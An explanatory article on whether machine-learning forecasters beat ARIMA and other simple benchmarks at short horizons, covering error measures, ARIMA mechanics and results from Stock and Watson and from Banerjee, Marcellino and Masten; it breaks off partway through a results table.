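# Do machine-learning forecasters beat simple univariate benchmarks such as ARIMA, especially at short horizons?

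## What is being compared, and how accuracy is measured

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity, such as a country's inflation rate or the load on a power grid, from its past values. The best-known statistical models for this, the ARIMA family, use only the series' own history. Machine-learning methods can also use hundreds of other series and fit relationships that a linear model misses. Forecasters have long argued over whether these theoretical advantages produce more accurate forecasts in practice, especially one or a few periods ahead.

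The argument persists because it is easy to fit the past well. A curve with sixty adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through sixty months of data, noise included, and then give an absurd forecast for month sixty-one. Statisticians call this overfitting. Workshop slides from DHIS2, a health-information platform, state that enough parameters always produce a perfect fit. Complex models often describe the past better than a simple rule such as "next month will look like this month" but forecast no better, because the simple rule has few or no coefficients to get wrong. However, the simple rule uses only the series itself, so a richer model should be able to improve on it if other data contain useful information.

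### Models that use only the series' own past

A univariate model forecasts a series using only its own past values. The simplest is the random walk, or naive, forecast, which sets all future values equal to the latest one. Its seasonal version repeats the last seasonal cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure.

An autoregression (AR) is a regression of a series on its own recent values. For example, it might relate this month's inflation to inflation in the previous two months. ARIMA can also model changes in the series instead of its levels (differencing) and use its own recent forecast errors as inputs. SARIMA adds terms for the same point in earlier seasons, such as the value twelve months ago. Exponential smoothing, a close relative, forecasts with a weighted average of past values that gives older values less weight.

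These rules can be very hard to improve on. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a guide for people who come to forecasting from machine learning, point out that if each change in a series is pure noise around zero, the naive forecast is the best possible one in theory. Any method that appears to beat it on such a series has been lucky. They list stock prices and wind speed among the series that come close to this. (Their own use of "univariate" is looser than the usual one, since it lets a model take in outside variables so long as it forecasts a single target.)

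### Multivariate models and machine learning

A multivariate model also uses other series as predictors. The simplest is an ordinary regression of next month's inflation on past inflation, unemployment and the oil price. Each predictor adds a coefficient to estimate, and with 120 predictors and 240 months of data the estimates become so noisy that the forecasts can be worse than with no predictors.

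Machine-learning forecasters are flexible models that people fit with some explicit control of overfitting. The boundary is loose. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, remark that one could well count ARIMA as machine learning too. The main methods are these:

- LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of its coefficients. The penalty shrinks them all and sets many to exactly zero, so the method also selects predictors.
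- A random forest is an average of hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no rules; in an example from the chapter *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in the same textbook, the forecast is 10 from July to September, 2 in December and January, and 7 otherwise. One deep tree overfits badly. A forest grows each tree on a random part of the data and with a random subset of predictors, and much of the noise cancels in the average.
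- Boosted trees come one after another. Each new tree, usually a very small one, predicts the errors that the earlier trees left, and the forecast is the sum of them all.
- A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until past inputs produce something close to the values that followed them. Recurrent networks, among them the LSTM, also carry information forward from one time step to the next.

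A neural network trained on a few years of monthly data from one series will usually give erratic forecasts, because it has far more connections than the series has observations. Forecasters therefore often train one network on many series at once, which is called a global model. A local model, such as the usual ARIMA, is fitted separately to each series. A pretrained forecasting model is a large network that its developers train on a huge collection of series and users apply to new ones without refitting. A forecast combination is an average of the forecasts of several models.

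A random forest's forecast is an average of outcomes in its training data, so it can never fall outside their range. If the target is a price index that rises every year, the forest will keep lagging behind it. Training the forest on changes instead of levels fixes this, and taking changes is all that ARIMA's differencing does. Hewamalage and colleagues object to papers that claim ARIMA can handle such series but machine learning cannot, because anyone can difference the data before training a forest. Comparing an ARIMA on changes with a forest on raw levels mostly measures how well the researcher prepared the data.

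### Two comparisons that get mixed up

Machine-learning forecasters usually differ from ARIMA in both the information they use and the mathematical form of the model. Either can vary without the other.

| | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula |
|---|---|---|
| The series' own past only | Random walk, AR, ARIMA, SARIMA | Random forest, boosted trees or neural network on past values of the series |
| Other series as well | Regression with added predictors, LASSO | Random forest, boosted trees or neural network on many predictors |

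If a random forest with 100 economic predictors forecasts inflation better than an autoregression, that result alone doesn't show why. The predictors may contain information that inflation's own past lacks, in which case a LASSO on the same 100 predictors should do about as well. Or the relationship may be nonlinear, for example if inflation responds to unemployment only when unemployment is very low, in which case the forest should forecast better than any linear model using the same data. The only way to find out is to run the models in the other cells of the table, which is a lot more work and which many papers skip.

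LASSO is a linear regression, but its penalty and its ability to handle many predictors are characteristic of machine learning, and most economists classify it that way. A reported win for machine learning may therefore mean only that a linear regression with many predictors and a well-chosen penalty beat the benchmark.

### How far ahead is "short"?

The forecast horizon, h, is the number of periods from the forecast origin (the last date for which the model has data) to the date being forecast. A forecast at h=1 is for the next period.

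The length of time a horizon h covers depends on how often the data are recorded. For monthly inflation, h=1 is one month and h=12 is a year. For the daily volatility of a share price, meaning how widely the price swings, h=1 is the next trading day and h=22 is roughly one month of trading. For hourly electricity demand, h=24 is the same hour tomorrow, and a forecast one month ahead would need h=720. A claim that a method "wins at short horizons" therefore means little without the unit of time, since one month is the shortest horizon for monthly inflation but a long one for hourly electricity demand.

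The number of steps ahead matters as well as the calendar time, because different features of a series dominate at different horizons. Hewamalage and colleagues contrast a forecast one step ahead, where the latest fluctuations may count most, with one 400 steps ahead, where these may be irrelevant and the forecast depends almost entirely on trend and seasonality. The best method, the useful inputs and the achievable accuracy may all differ between the two, and an average over all horizons hides these differences.

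A careless set-up can also shorten the horizon unnoticed. A "one-day-ahead" model that uses averages over the whole of today cannot be run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five can only use it as a same-day model.

### Testing on data the model has not used

A close fit to past data is weak evidence of forecast accuracy, so forecasters judge models out of sample, on data later than any used for fitting. The crude way is to split the series once, fit the model to the earlier part and forecast the rest. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a sudden level shift near the split can make a poor model look better than a good one. A single split also gives only one forecast per horizon for each series.

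The usual remedy is to move the forecast date forward. For example, with monthly data ending in December 2019, the researcher fits each model on data up to December 2009 and forecasts January 2010 (h=1) and December 2010 (h=12). The researcher then adds January's actual value to the data and forecasts again. Repeating this to the end of the data gives 120 forecasts at h=1 and 109 at h=12. The sample can grow at each step (an expanding window) or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest month (a rolling window), which helps if the economy has changed since the old data were recorded.

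Details of the comparison, such as how often each model is re-estimated, can favour one side. Forecasters commonly re-estimate ARIMA at every step because this takes almost no time, but they often retrain large machine-learning models only occasionally and feed them the new data in between.

Moving the forecast date forward doesn't by itself keep later data out of the model. Hewamalage and colleagues describe leaks that are easy to miss, such as smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it, which lets later values affect earlier ones. Choosing a model can also leak information from the test period. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a paper about forecasts for smallholder farmers, gives the invented case of a group that trains a rainfall model on 2000–2020 and reports good results for 2021–2025, but whose forecasts prove much worse in use. This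 can happen if the group tried dozens of versions and kept the one that scored best on 2021–2025, because those years then became part of the training. The paper also calls for developers to compare any forecast with simple baselines, including persistence, which is the weather forecaster's name for the naive forecast.

### The RMSE ratio

Most economic studies compare two models on one series by their root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. The RMSE ratio is a model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the model is more accurate than the benchmark. Here is an invented example with four months of inflation, in percent.

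| Month | Actual | AR forecast | AR miss | Forest forecast | Forest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| February | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| March | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| April | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The autoregression's squared errors average 0.09, so its RMSE is 0.3. The forest's squared errors average 0.04, so its RMSE is 0.2. The RMSE ratio is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, which means the forest's typical error is a third smaller.

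That third comes entirely from April, however, when the autoregression missed badly and squaring gave the miss a lot of weight. The autoregression was closer in January and February, and without April the ratio would be 1.04 and the autoregression would win. Real test periods are longer, but one volatile episode can dominate them in the same way.

Some papers report the ratio of mean squared errors without taking the square root, which makes every gain look bigger. The chapter *Error measures* in the textbook by Kolassa and colleagues gives an example in which a model has a mean squared error of 8 and the benchmark has 10. That ratio is 0.8, while the RMSE ratio for the same forecasts is 0.89. Neither ratio shows how large the errors were or whether the benchmark was any good.

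### MASE

An RMSE ratio suits one series, but averaging over thousands of series on different scales requires errors in a common unit. Percentage errors are undefined when the actual value is zero, because they divide by that value. Hyndman and Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), gave as examples the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, both of which include zeros. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead, which divides the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute error of a naive one-step forecast on the training data.

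Suppose a shop sold 20, 24, 21, 26 and 22 units in its first five weeks. The week-to-week changes are 4, 3, 5 and 4, so the naive forecast, which repeats the previous week's sales, would have missed by 4 on average. A model then forecasts the next three weeks and misses by 2, 3 and 4 units, an average of 3. Its MASE is 3/4, or 0.75. Suppose also that for a warehouse, the naive forecast missed by 400 on average in the past and the model misses by 500, for a MASE of 1.25. The average MASE is 1.0, with the shop and the warehouse counting equally. In raw units the average miss would be 251.5, almost all of it from the warehouse.

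At horizons beyond one step, a forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast. The denominator is the average error of naive forecasts one step ahead, while the numerator may come from forecasts many steps ahead, which are harder to make. On a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so the naive forecast itself scores about 2 at h=4, and a model that scores 1.5 there has an error 25% lower. The denominator can instead use a naive forecast at the same horizon, or a seasonal one, but the result is then not comparable with a standard MASE.

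MASE and RMSE also favour different forecasts, because absolute error is smallest on average when the forecast is the median of the possible outcomes, and squared error when it is the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that score every method on absolute error after training only their own method to minimise it, while the rivals minimised squared error. The difference becomes serious when the data are skewed. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, the constant forecast with the lowest absolute error, and so the lowest MASE, is zero every day, which is useless for deciding how much stock to order.

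## How an ARIMA forecast works and why it is strong one step ahead

The benchmark in most of these comparisons is an ARIMA model or a plain autoregression. The simplest useful version is the first-order autoregression, AR(1), which looks back one period:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the value in period t, c is a constant, and φ (phi) is the share of the previous value that carries over. The last term, εₜ, is the shock, the part of the new value that the series' past gives no hint of. Shocks average zero and have variance σ². If φ lies between −1 and 1, the series keeps returning to a mean, μ = c/(1 − φ), and the equation can take a handier form:

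yₜ − μ = φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

With φ = 0.9, nine-tenths of any gap from the mean carries over to the next period. With φ = 1, the series has no tendency to return to a mean and is a random walk.

### ARIMA and SARIMA

An ARIMA(p,d,q) model uses p past values and q past shocks, after differencing the series d times. In ARIMA(1,1,1), for example, the model describes the change zₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁:

zₜ = c + φzₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

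The θ term lets part of last period's surprise carry over into this one. For the general case, statisticians write B for "one period back", so that Byₜ = yₜ₋₁ and (1 − B)yₜ is the latest change:

φ(B)(1 − B)ᵈyₜ = c + θ(B)εₜ

Here φ(B) is 1 − φ₁B − … − φₚBᵖ, and θ(B) is 1 + θ₁B + θ₂B² + …, up to the power q.

SARIMA, written ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)ₘ, adds the same three ingredients at the seasonal lag m, which is 12 for monthly data:

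Φ(Bᵐ)φ(B)(1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ(1 − B)ᵈyₜ = c + Θ(Bᵐ)θ(B)εₜ

The factor (1 − B¹²) turns a monthly series into changes from the same month a year earlier. The random walk is ARIMA(0,1,0), and simple exponential smoothing is ARIMA(0,1,1). Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) point out in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* that all linear exponential smoothing methods are special cases of ARIMA, but nonlinear ones, such as those with multiplicative seasonality, are not.

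### How software chooses the model

Choosing p, d and q has a reputation as a matter of judgment, but software now does it in seconds. Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm, from a widely used package for the statistical language R, works in this order:

1. It decides whether to take a seasonal difference, using a test of whether the seasonal pattern is stable or shifts over time.
2. It runs the KPSS test, which starts from the assumption that the series needs no differencing. If the test rejects that, the algorithm differences the data and tests again, until the test no longer rejects.
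3. It searches over p, q, P and Q for the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC).
4. It forecasts with the winner.

The criterion is AIC = −2 log L + 2(p + q + P + Q + k), where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and k is 1 if the model has a constant. Adding a coefficient therefore lowers the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The AIC can't be used to choose the number of differences, because likelihoods for differently differenced data are not comparable. Hyndman and Khandakar chose the KPSS test for this, which starts by assuming that the data are stationary. Most alternatives start from the opposite assumption, which leads to too much differencing and worse forecasts.

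Even with p and q up to 3 and P and Q up to 1, there are 480 candidate models. The algorithm fits four simple models and starts from the best one. It then tries up to seventeen close variations, switches to any that improves the AIC, and repeats until none does. For the logarithms of 240 months of overseas visitor numbers to Australia, it chose ARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,2)₁₂ with a constant, which has five coefficients.

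Later software has kept the scheme but changed details. The R Documentation page for *ARIMA {fable}* lists two defaults, the AIC corrected for small samples and a limit of six on p + q + P + Q. The course notes *Seasonal ARIMA* recommend using a measure of seasonal strength to decide on seasonal differencing, because the older tests have trouble with cycles longer than 12 periods. The measure is one minus the ratio of the variance of the irregular part to the variance of the sum of the seasonal and irregular parts, and a value of 0.64 or more means the series needs a seasonal difference.

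### How the error grows with the horizon

To forecast an AR(1) two periods ahead, apply the equation twice:

yₜ₊₂ − μ = φ²(yₜ − μ) + φεₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂

Nobody knows the future shocks, so the best guess for each is zero. Repeating the substitution h times gives the forecast μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ) and the forecast error

εₜ₊ₕ + φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²ʰ⁻²), which is a geometric series with the sum

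σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

In an invented example, a monthly index of business confidence has a mean of 100, a latest value of 104, φ = 0.9 and σ = 1.

| Horizon | Forecast | Error variance | RMSE | RMSE of the naive forecast | Share of the index's variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 103.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 19% |
| 3 months | 102.9 | 2.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 47% |
| 6 months | 102.1 | 3.78 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 72% |
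| 12 months | 101.1 | 4.84 | 2.20 | 2.75 | 92% |

One month ahead, the autoregression explains 81% of the variation in the index with two coefficients. The naive forecast, which has no coefficients, is less than 3% behind. By twelve months ahead, the autoregression's forecast has almost returned to the mean and is little better than always forecasting 100.

### Why rivals have little room at h=1

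In the table, the only error one month ahead is next month's shock. If the index follows an AR(1), no model that uses only the index's own past can beat this forecast, and a flexible one will probably do worse because it fits some noise. Choosing the model by AIC also suits this horizon because, as R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* notes, the AIC approximates the out-of-sample squared error one step ahead.

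To beat the ARIMA benchmark, a model that uses other data has to predict part of the shock. Suppose ten predictors together explain 5% of the benchmark's error variance, which would be a good result for a macroeconomic series. If the forecaster knew their true coefficients, the mean squared error would fall by 5% and the RMSE by about 2.5%, since √0.95 is about 0.975.

But the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients. With n observations, the estimated coefficient on a predictor x has a sampling variance of about σ²/(n·Var(x)). The forecast multiplies the error in that coefficient by x, so each coefficient adds about σ²/n to the squared error on average, whatever the scale of x. Ten coefficients estimated from 100 observations add about 10%, which raises the RMSE by about 5%. If the predictors' information cuts the squared error by 5%, the net effect is 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045, so the RMSE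 is about 2% worse than the benchmark's even though the predictors are informative.

This arithmetic assumes least-squares estimation, predictors unrelated to the series' own past, independent shocks of constant variance, and a relationship that stays the same in the test period. The k/n rule for k coefficients also slightly understates the rival model's estimation error when k is not small relative to n.

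| Case | Error variance explained | Extra coefficients | Observations | Change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10 | 100 | +2.2% |
| Longer sample | 5% | 10 | 500 | −1.6% |
| Stronger predictors | 15% | 10 | 100 | −3.3% |
| Same predictors, shrunken coefficients | 5% | 10 | 100 | −0.9% |

The break-even sample for the starting case is 190 observations, which is almost sixteen years of monthly data but only eight days of hourly data. This partly explains why electricity load and inflation forecasters have such different experiences with large models. Long samples also hurt the benchmark. According to the textbook section *Forecasting very long time series*, simple models often work well as approximations up to about 200 observations, but with more data the difference between the model and the real process starts to become obvious.

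The last row shows the effect of shrinking the estimated coefficients, as LASSO does. Multiplying all ten by a number λ between 0 and 1 loses some signal but also multiplies the variance from estimation noise by λ². The best λ here is about 0.34, and anything below about 0.69 beats the benchmark, so the forecaster doesn't need to choose it precisely. Ridge regression, a relative of LASSO, does roughly this. The gain over the benchmark is still under 1%.

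In principle, there is more error to remove at longer horizons. Suppose a predictor explains 5% of each month's shock and pushes all of the next twelve shocks in the same direction. With φ = 0.9, these effects accumulate, and the predictor explains about 36% of the error variance at twelve months, enough to cut the RMSE by a fifth. But few predictors hold their direction for a year. In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann used 170 US macroeconomic series and condensed many predictors into a few common factors, which left few extra coefficients to estimate. This improved forecasts for many of the series, particularly at short horizons. Small gains are therefore possible one step ahead if the model has few enough extra coefficients.

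### Iterated and direct forecasts

There are two ways to reach month twelve. An iterated forecast uses a one-month model repeatedly and feeds each forecast back in as if it were data, as the AR(1) calculation above did. A direct forecast comes from a separate regression for each horizon, here of the value twelve months later on today's value:

yₜ₊₁₂ = b + ρyₜ + error

If the index follows an AR(1), ρ equals φ¹², or 0.28, and both methods estimate the same number. The iterated method estimates it more precisely, because ten years of monthly data contain about 120 one-month steps but only ten separate twelve-month ones. If the one-month model is wrong, however, iterating repeats its error at each of the twelve steps, while the direct regression estimates the twelve-month relationship without relying on that model. At h=1 the two methods are identical.

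*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested both methods on 170 monthly US series, with forecasts from 1979 to 2002 at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Iterated forecasts usually won, and their lead grew with the horizon. With twelve lags in both models, the direct forecasts' mean squared error was on average 1% higher at three months, 3% higher at twelve and 10% higher at 24. Theorists had tended to favour direct forecasts, reasoning that short autoregressions are surely wrong to some degree.

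Prices, wages and money were the exception. For those 35 series, with four lags, direct forecasts had a mean squared error 13% lower than iterated forecasts at twelve months. The advantage disappeared when both models had twelve lags, so the problem was too few lags, not iteration. Marcellino and colleagues traced the problem to a large moving-average coefficient, the θ in the ARIMA equation, which exceeded 0.9 in some of the series they examined. An autoregression needs many lags to approximate such a term. At 0.9, the first four lags carry about a third of the total weight. This is one reason why an ARMA(1,1) model of changes in inflation is harder to beat than a short autoregression.

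Nonlinear machine-learning models are harder to iterate than ARIMA. The average of a nonlinear function generally differs from the function evaluated at the average, so using the month-one forecast as an input gives a biased forecast for month two. Researchers often avoid this problem by training a separate model for each horizon. A twelve-month comparison between an iterated ARIMA and a directly trained random forest therefore also compares iterated with direct forecasting, and the evidence on linear models suggests that direct forecasting is less accurate in small samples.

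### Where ARIMA breaks

ARIMA assumes that the future will behave like the past, after any differencing. Three common situations violate this.

Suppose the confidence index jumps permanently to 110. No model based only on the index's past values can predict the jump, but the stationary AR(1) also forecasts poorly afterwards. Its forecasts keep reverting towards 100, so the twelve-month forecast it produces from 110 is 102.8, which is 7.2 too low every month until re-estimation adjusts the model to the new level. A model with d = 1 forecasts 110 as soon as the jump appears in the data, but it also forecasts that a one-month blip will be permanent.

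An ARIMA model with d = 1 and a constant handles saturating growth poorly because its long-run forecast is a straight line. If the share of households with broadband has risen by 8 points a year and stands at 80%, the model forecasts 104% in three years. Fitting the model to the log-odds of the share keeps forecasts below 100%, but there is no such easy fix when the ceiling is unknown, as with sales of a new product.

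Seasonal effects are hard to estimate from only a few seasonal cycles. With two years of monthly data, the estimate of December's effect comes from two Decembers, and a seasonal difference leaves 12 usable observations out of 24. The chapter *Know your time series* in the textbook by Kolassa and colleagues gives minimum histories of 17 months for monthly data and nine quarters for quarterly data. It warns that with too little data, finding false seasonality is a much greater danger than missing real seasonality. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, add that meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee adequate estimates, because noisier series need more data.

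A complex local model has even less information to learn from in that last case, but a global model might do better, and so might a forecaster who knows that toy sales rise in December.

### An early test: 215 US series

In the late 1990s, Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series* provided one of the larger early comparisons of linear and nonlinear forecasters. Every model used only past values of the series it was forecasting, so the study separates the value of nonlinearity from that of extra predictors.

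The study forecast 215 monthly US series, including production, employment, prices, interest rates and exchange rates, 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. For most series the forecasts ran from 1973 to 1996. It re-estimated every model each month using only earlier data, and fitted a separate model for each horizon instead of iterating one-month forecasts. The 49 methods were autoregressions, exponential smoothing, small neural networks, smooth-transition autoregressions and the no-change forecast. A smooth-transition autoregression blends two autoregressions, with weights that depend on, for example, how much the series has grown over the past six months. The networks had one or three lags as inputs and at most three units in the first hidden layer, which is very small by current standards.

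Stock and Watson also added a safety rule. Whenever a model forecast a bigger change than the series had ever shown, they used a forecast of no change instead, as a sensible human forecaster might.

The table gives the mean squared error of selected methods divided by that of an autoregression with four lags, averaged over the series. The gaps would be about half as large if the ratios used RMSE.

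| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, with a test for differencing and automatic lag choice | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Neural network, with the same test | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Neural network, never differenced | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| Smooth-transition autoregression | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Exponential smoothing, with the test | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| No change | 1.76 | 2.14 | 1.83 |
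| Simple average of all 49 methods | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Neural networks ranked just ahead of autoregressions at one month and behind them at six and twelve. Some version of the network was the most accurate method for 40% of the series at one month but only about 17% at twelve. The networks' average lead at one month was tiny and depended on the safety rule. Without that rule, autoregressions were the best single methods at every horizon, because the networks occasionally produced forecasts that were wrong by a factor of ten. Differencing mattered far more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear formula, as the two network rows show.

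The 40% figure also overstates how useful the networks would have been in practice, because it relies on hindsight. There were fifteen versions of the network, and nobody in 1980 could have known which one would suit which series. Stock and Watson simulated a forecaster who always switched to the method with the best record so far. On average, this forecaster did no better than the four-lag autoregression at one month and worse at the longer horizons. Better optimisation would probably not have helped the networks, since fitting the past more closely neither improved nor worsened the forecasts on average.

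Stock and Watson made all their forecasts directly, and the later finding on iterated forecasts suggests that this, if anything, put the autoregressions at a slight disadvantage at six and twelve months. But they tested only two families of nonlinear model, and acknowledged that networks with more lags or with recurrent connections might have done better.

In a comparison of an autoregression, a neural network and a smooth-transition model, all with automatic settings, the neural network was the most accurate one month ahead for eight of the eleven interest rates but only three of the ten trade series.

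Forecast combination was the clearest winner. Averaging all 49 methods cut mean squared error relative to the benchmark by 5% at one month and 13% at twelve, consistent with there being less to gain one step ahead. Averages of nonlinear models did well even though most of the individual models did badly. Stock and Watson found this surprising because forecasts are usually combined to bring together different information, and here every method used the same past values.

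## Adding more predictors: the tests by Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten

Stock and Watson's 49 methods all forecast a series from its own past values. Economists have long hoped to do better with leading indicators, series that tend to move before the one being forecast. New orders, for example, may fall before output does. In *Leading Indicators for Euro-area Inflation and GDP Growth*, Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten (2003) tested 62 such series against an autoregression. All their models are linear, so any gain over the benchmark has to come from the extra data.

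Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten used 46 quarterly euro-area series, including wages, interest rates, exchange rates, money, prices and government budgets. They added 16 US series because many economists expected European growth to follow American growth. The main dataset, built for a European Central Bank model, consists largely of weighted sums of national figures because the euro area did not exist for most of the sample.

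Banerjee and colleagues first estimated each model on data from 1975 to 1984 and forecast the next eight quarters. They then added a year of data, estimated the models again and forecast the following eight quarters, and repeated this until the estimation data ran to the end of 1998. This gave 15 evaluation periods, each starting in the first quarter of a year.

### Averaging over horizons instead of dates

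Banerjee and colleagues measured accuracy with RMSE-h, the square root of the average squared error over the h quarters following a single forecast date. The usual RMSE instead averages squared errors over many forecast dates at a fixed horizon. Suppose a forecast made at the end of 1992 is wrong by 0.5 percentage points in each quarter of 1993 and by 1.5 points in each quarter of 1994. The average squared error is (4 × 0.25 + 4 × 2.25)/8 = 1.25, so the RMSE-8 is 1.12.

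They chose this measure because a central bank uses one model for all horizons and wants to know whether it works every year. A single average could hide the years in which an indicator forecasts badly. But later errors are larger and dominate the measure. In the example, the second year supplies nine-tenths of the total squared error, so RMSE-8 is a poor guide to accuracy one quarter ahead.

### Four ways to use many indicators

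**Single indicators.** The simplest model adds one indicator, x, to an autoregression for inflation or GDP growth, y:

yₜ = α + β₁yₜ₋₁ + … + βₘyₜ₋ₘ + δ₁xₜ₋₁ + … + δₖxₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

The number of lags of each variable, m and k, can be up to six. Without the x terms, this is the benchmark autoregression.

The forecasts are iterated, so a forecast two quarters ahead requires next quarter's value of x, which is not yet known. In their main comparison, Banerjee and colleagues used the true value. They chose this "ex post" set-up to favour the indicators, since an indicator that loses even with this help is unlikely to be useful in practice. A direct regression for each horizon would not have needed future values, but they found that too cumbersome with so many indicators and horizons. A forecast one quarter ahead needs no future values, because the equation uses only past values of x.

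**Factor models.** Putting all 46 euro-area indicators into one regression with six lags each would mean estimating 276 coefficients from 40 quarters of data, which is impossible with least squares. A factor model assumes that a few common forces, f, drive most of the movement in all the indicators:

xᵢₜ = λᵢ₁f₁ₜ + … + λᵢᵣfᵣₜ + eᵢₜ

Here λᵢ₁ measures how strongly indicator i responds to the first factor, and eᵢₜ is movement specific to that indicator. Forecasters estimate the factors by principal components, which are weighted averages of the indicators that capture as much of their joint variation as possible. They then use the factors as predictors in place of the indicators. Banerjee and colleagues used six factors, which explained a little over half of the indicators' variance. The method's weakness is that it chooses factors for how well they summarise the indicators, regardless of whether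 they predict inflation.

**Automated selection.** PcGets, a program based on work by the econometricians David Hendry and Hans-Martin Krolzig, starts with a large regression and removes what it can:

1. The user specifies a general model with every variable and lag that might matter.
2. The program deletes the clearly insignificant terms, using a loose threshold such as 10%.
3. It tries many different orders of deleting further terms, and checks that each smaller model still describes the data adequately.
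4. It compares the surviving models and drops any whose explanatory power another survivor already covers.
5. If several remain, it merges them into a new general model and starts again, until one is left or the merged model repeats.

Banerjee and colleagues used PcGets to choose the lags in every model, including the benchmark, and to prune models with several indicators or factors. They tried a conservative setting, which keeps a variable only if it is significant at 1%, and a liberal one with a 5% threshold. Even a model with six lags of each of six factors, six lags of y and a constant has 43 coefficients, so they started these larger tests only with forecasts made at the end of 1990, when they had 64 quarters of data.

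**Pooling.** The last method leaves each single-indicator model as it is and takes the mean or the median of all their forecasts.

### Results when the indicators' future values are known

The table covers the 46 euro-area indicators and forecasts one to eight quarters ahead.

| | Inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in which the autoregression beat at least half of the indicator models | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
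| Indicators that beat the autoregression in more than half of the periods | 12 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Periods in which the best indicator beat the autoregression | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Periods in which the median of all indicator forecasts beat the autoregression | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

A forecaster who picked an indicator at random would therefore usually have done worse than one who used none. The best indicator always beat forecasting without one, but no indicator was best more than twice for either target. For inflation forecasts made at the end of 1984, the best indicator was commodity prices. It was the consumption deflator at the end of 1985 and the exchange rate at the end of 1986. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the changes to the different shocks that hit the economy in different years.

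The best indicator's 15 wins out of 15 rely on hindsight, as does the neural networks' 40% in Stock and Watson's study. With about 40 indicators tested, one would almost certainly beat the benchmark even if none contained any information.

Knowing the predictors' future values also inflates some of the better results. The consumption deflator, a price index for everything households buy, beat the autoregression for inflation in 11 of 15 periods, but its future values are nearly the same as future inflation. Wage growth did equally well and is also closely tied to prices. US inflation beat the autoregression in 11 periods too, though it was never the best predictor. US GDP growth and industrial production were surprisingly poor predictors of European GDP growth, each beating the autoregression only 4 times.

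It is unclear whether inflation returns to a fixed mean or behaves like a random walk, so Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with the change in inflation as the target. The benchmark autoregression did better against the indicator models in this version, beating at least half of them in 14 of 15 periods.

The combined methods had mixed results. For inflation, the US factors did best. With the conservative setting of PcGets, a model built from all six factors beat the autoregression in 8 of 9 periods, and its overall RMSE was about 12% lower. With the liberal setting, the model built from the same factors won in only 4 periods and tied in one. The gain is hard to trust because it depends so much on the significance threshold, and to achieve it a forecaster would also have needed to know the factors' future values.

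Other combinations forecast far worse than the autoregression, even though PcGets keeps only terms that fit the past well. One inflation model, built from the six US variables with the best individual records, had an RMSE-8 above 12 for forecasts made at the end of 1993 and 1994, compared with about 1.1 for the autoregression. For GDP growth, the model based on euro-area factors had an RMSE-8 of 20.7 for forecasts made at the end of 1992, compared with 2.5 for the autoregression.

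Pooled forecasts from the indicators did not beat the autoregression either. One model, which used trend productivity to forecast GDP growth from the end of 1998, had an RMSE-8 of 691. This made the mean of all the forecasts almost 13 times less accurate than the autoregression. The model did not distort the median, which was as accurate as the autoregression. Stock and Watson's safety rule would probably have prevented this error.

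### Forecasts someone could have made at the time

Banerjee and colleagues then removed most of the hindsight. At the end of 1992, for example, the forecaster estimates every single-indicator model on data up to 1990 and finds which one best forecasts 1991 and 1992. The forecaster then re-estimates that model on all the data up to the end of 1992 and forecasts 1993 and 1994 with it, using an autoregression to predict the indicator's future values.

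The table shows how often this procedure beat the benchmark. The last column is an RMSE ratio calculated from the errors Banerjee and colleagues list for each period. It combines all periods, so it also reflects the size of the wins and losses.

| Target | Quarters ahead | Periods won by the indicator | RMSE ratio over all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1 | 3 of 10 | 1.09 |
| Inflation | 1 to 4 | 7 of 10 | 1.08 |
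| Inflation | 1 to 8 | 2 of 9 | 1.09 |
| GDP growth | 1 | 7 of 10 | 0.94 |
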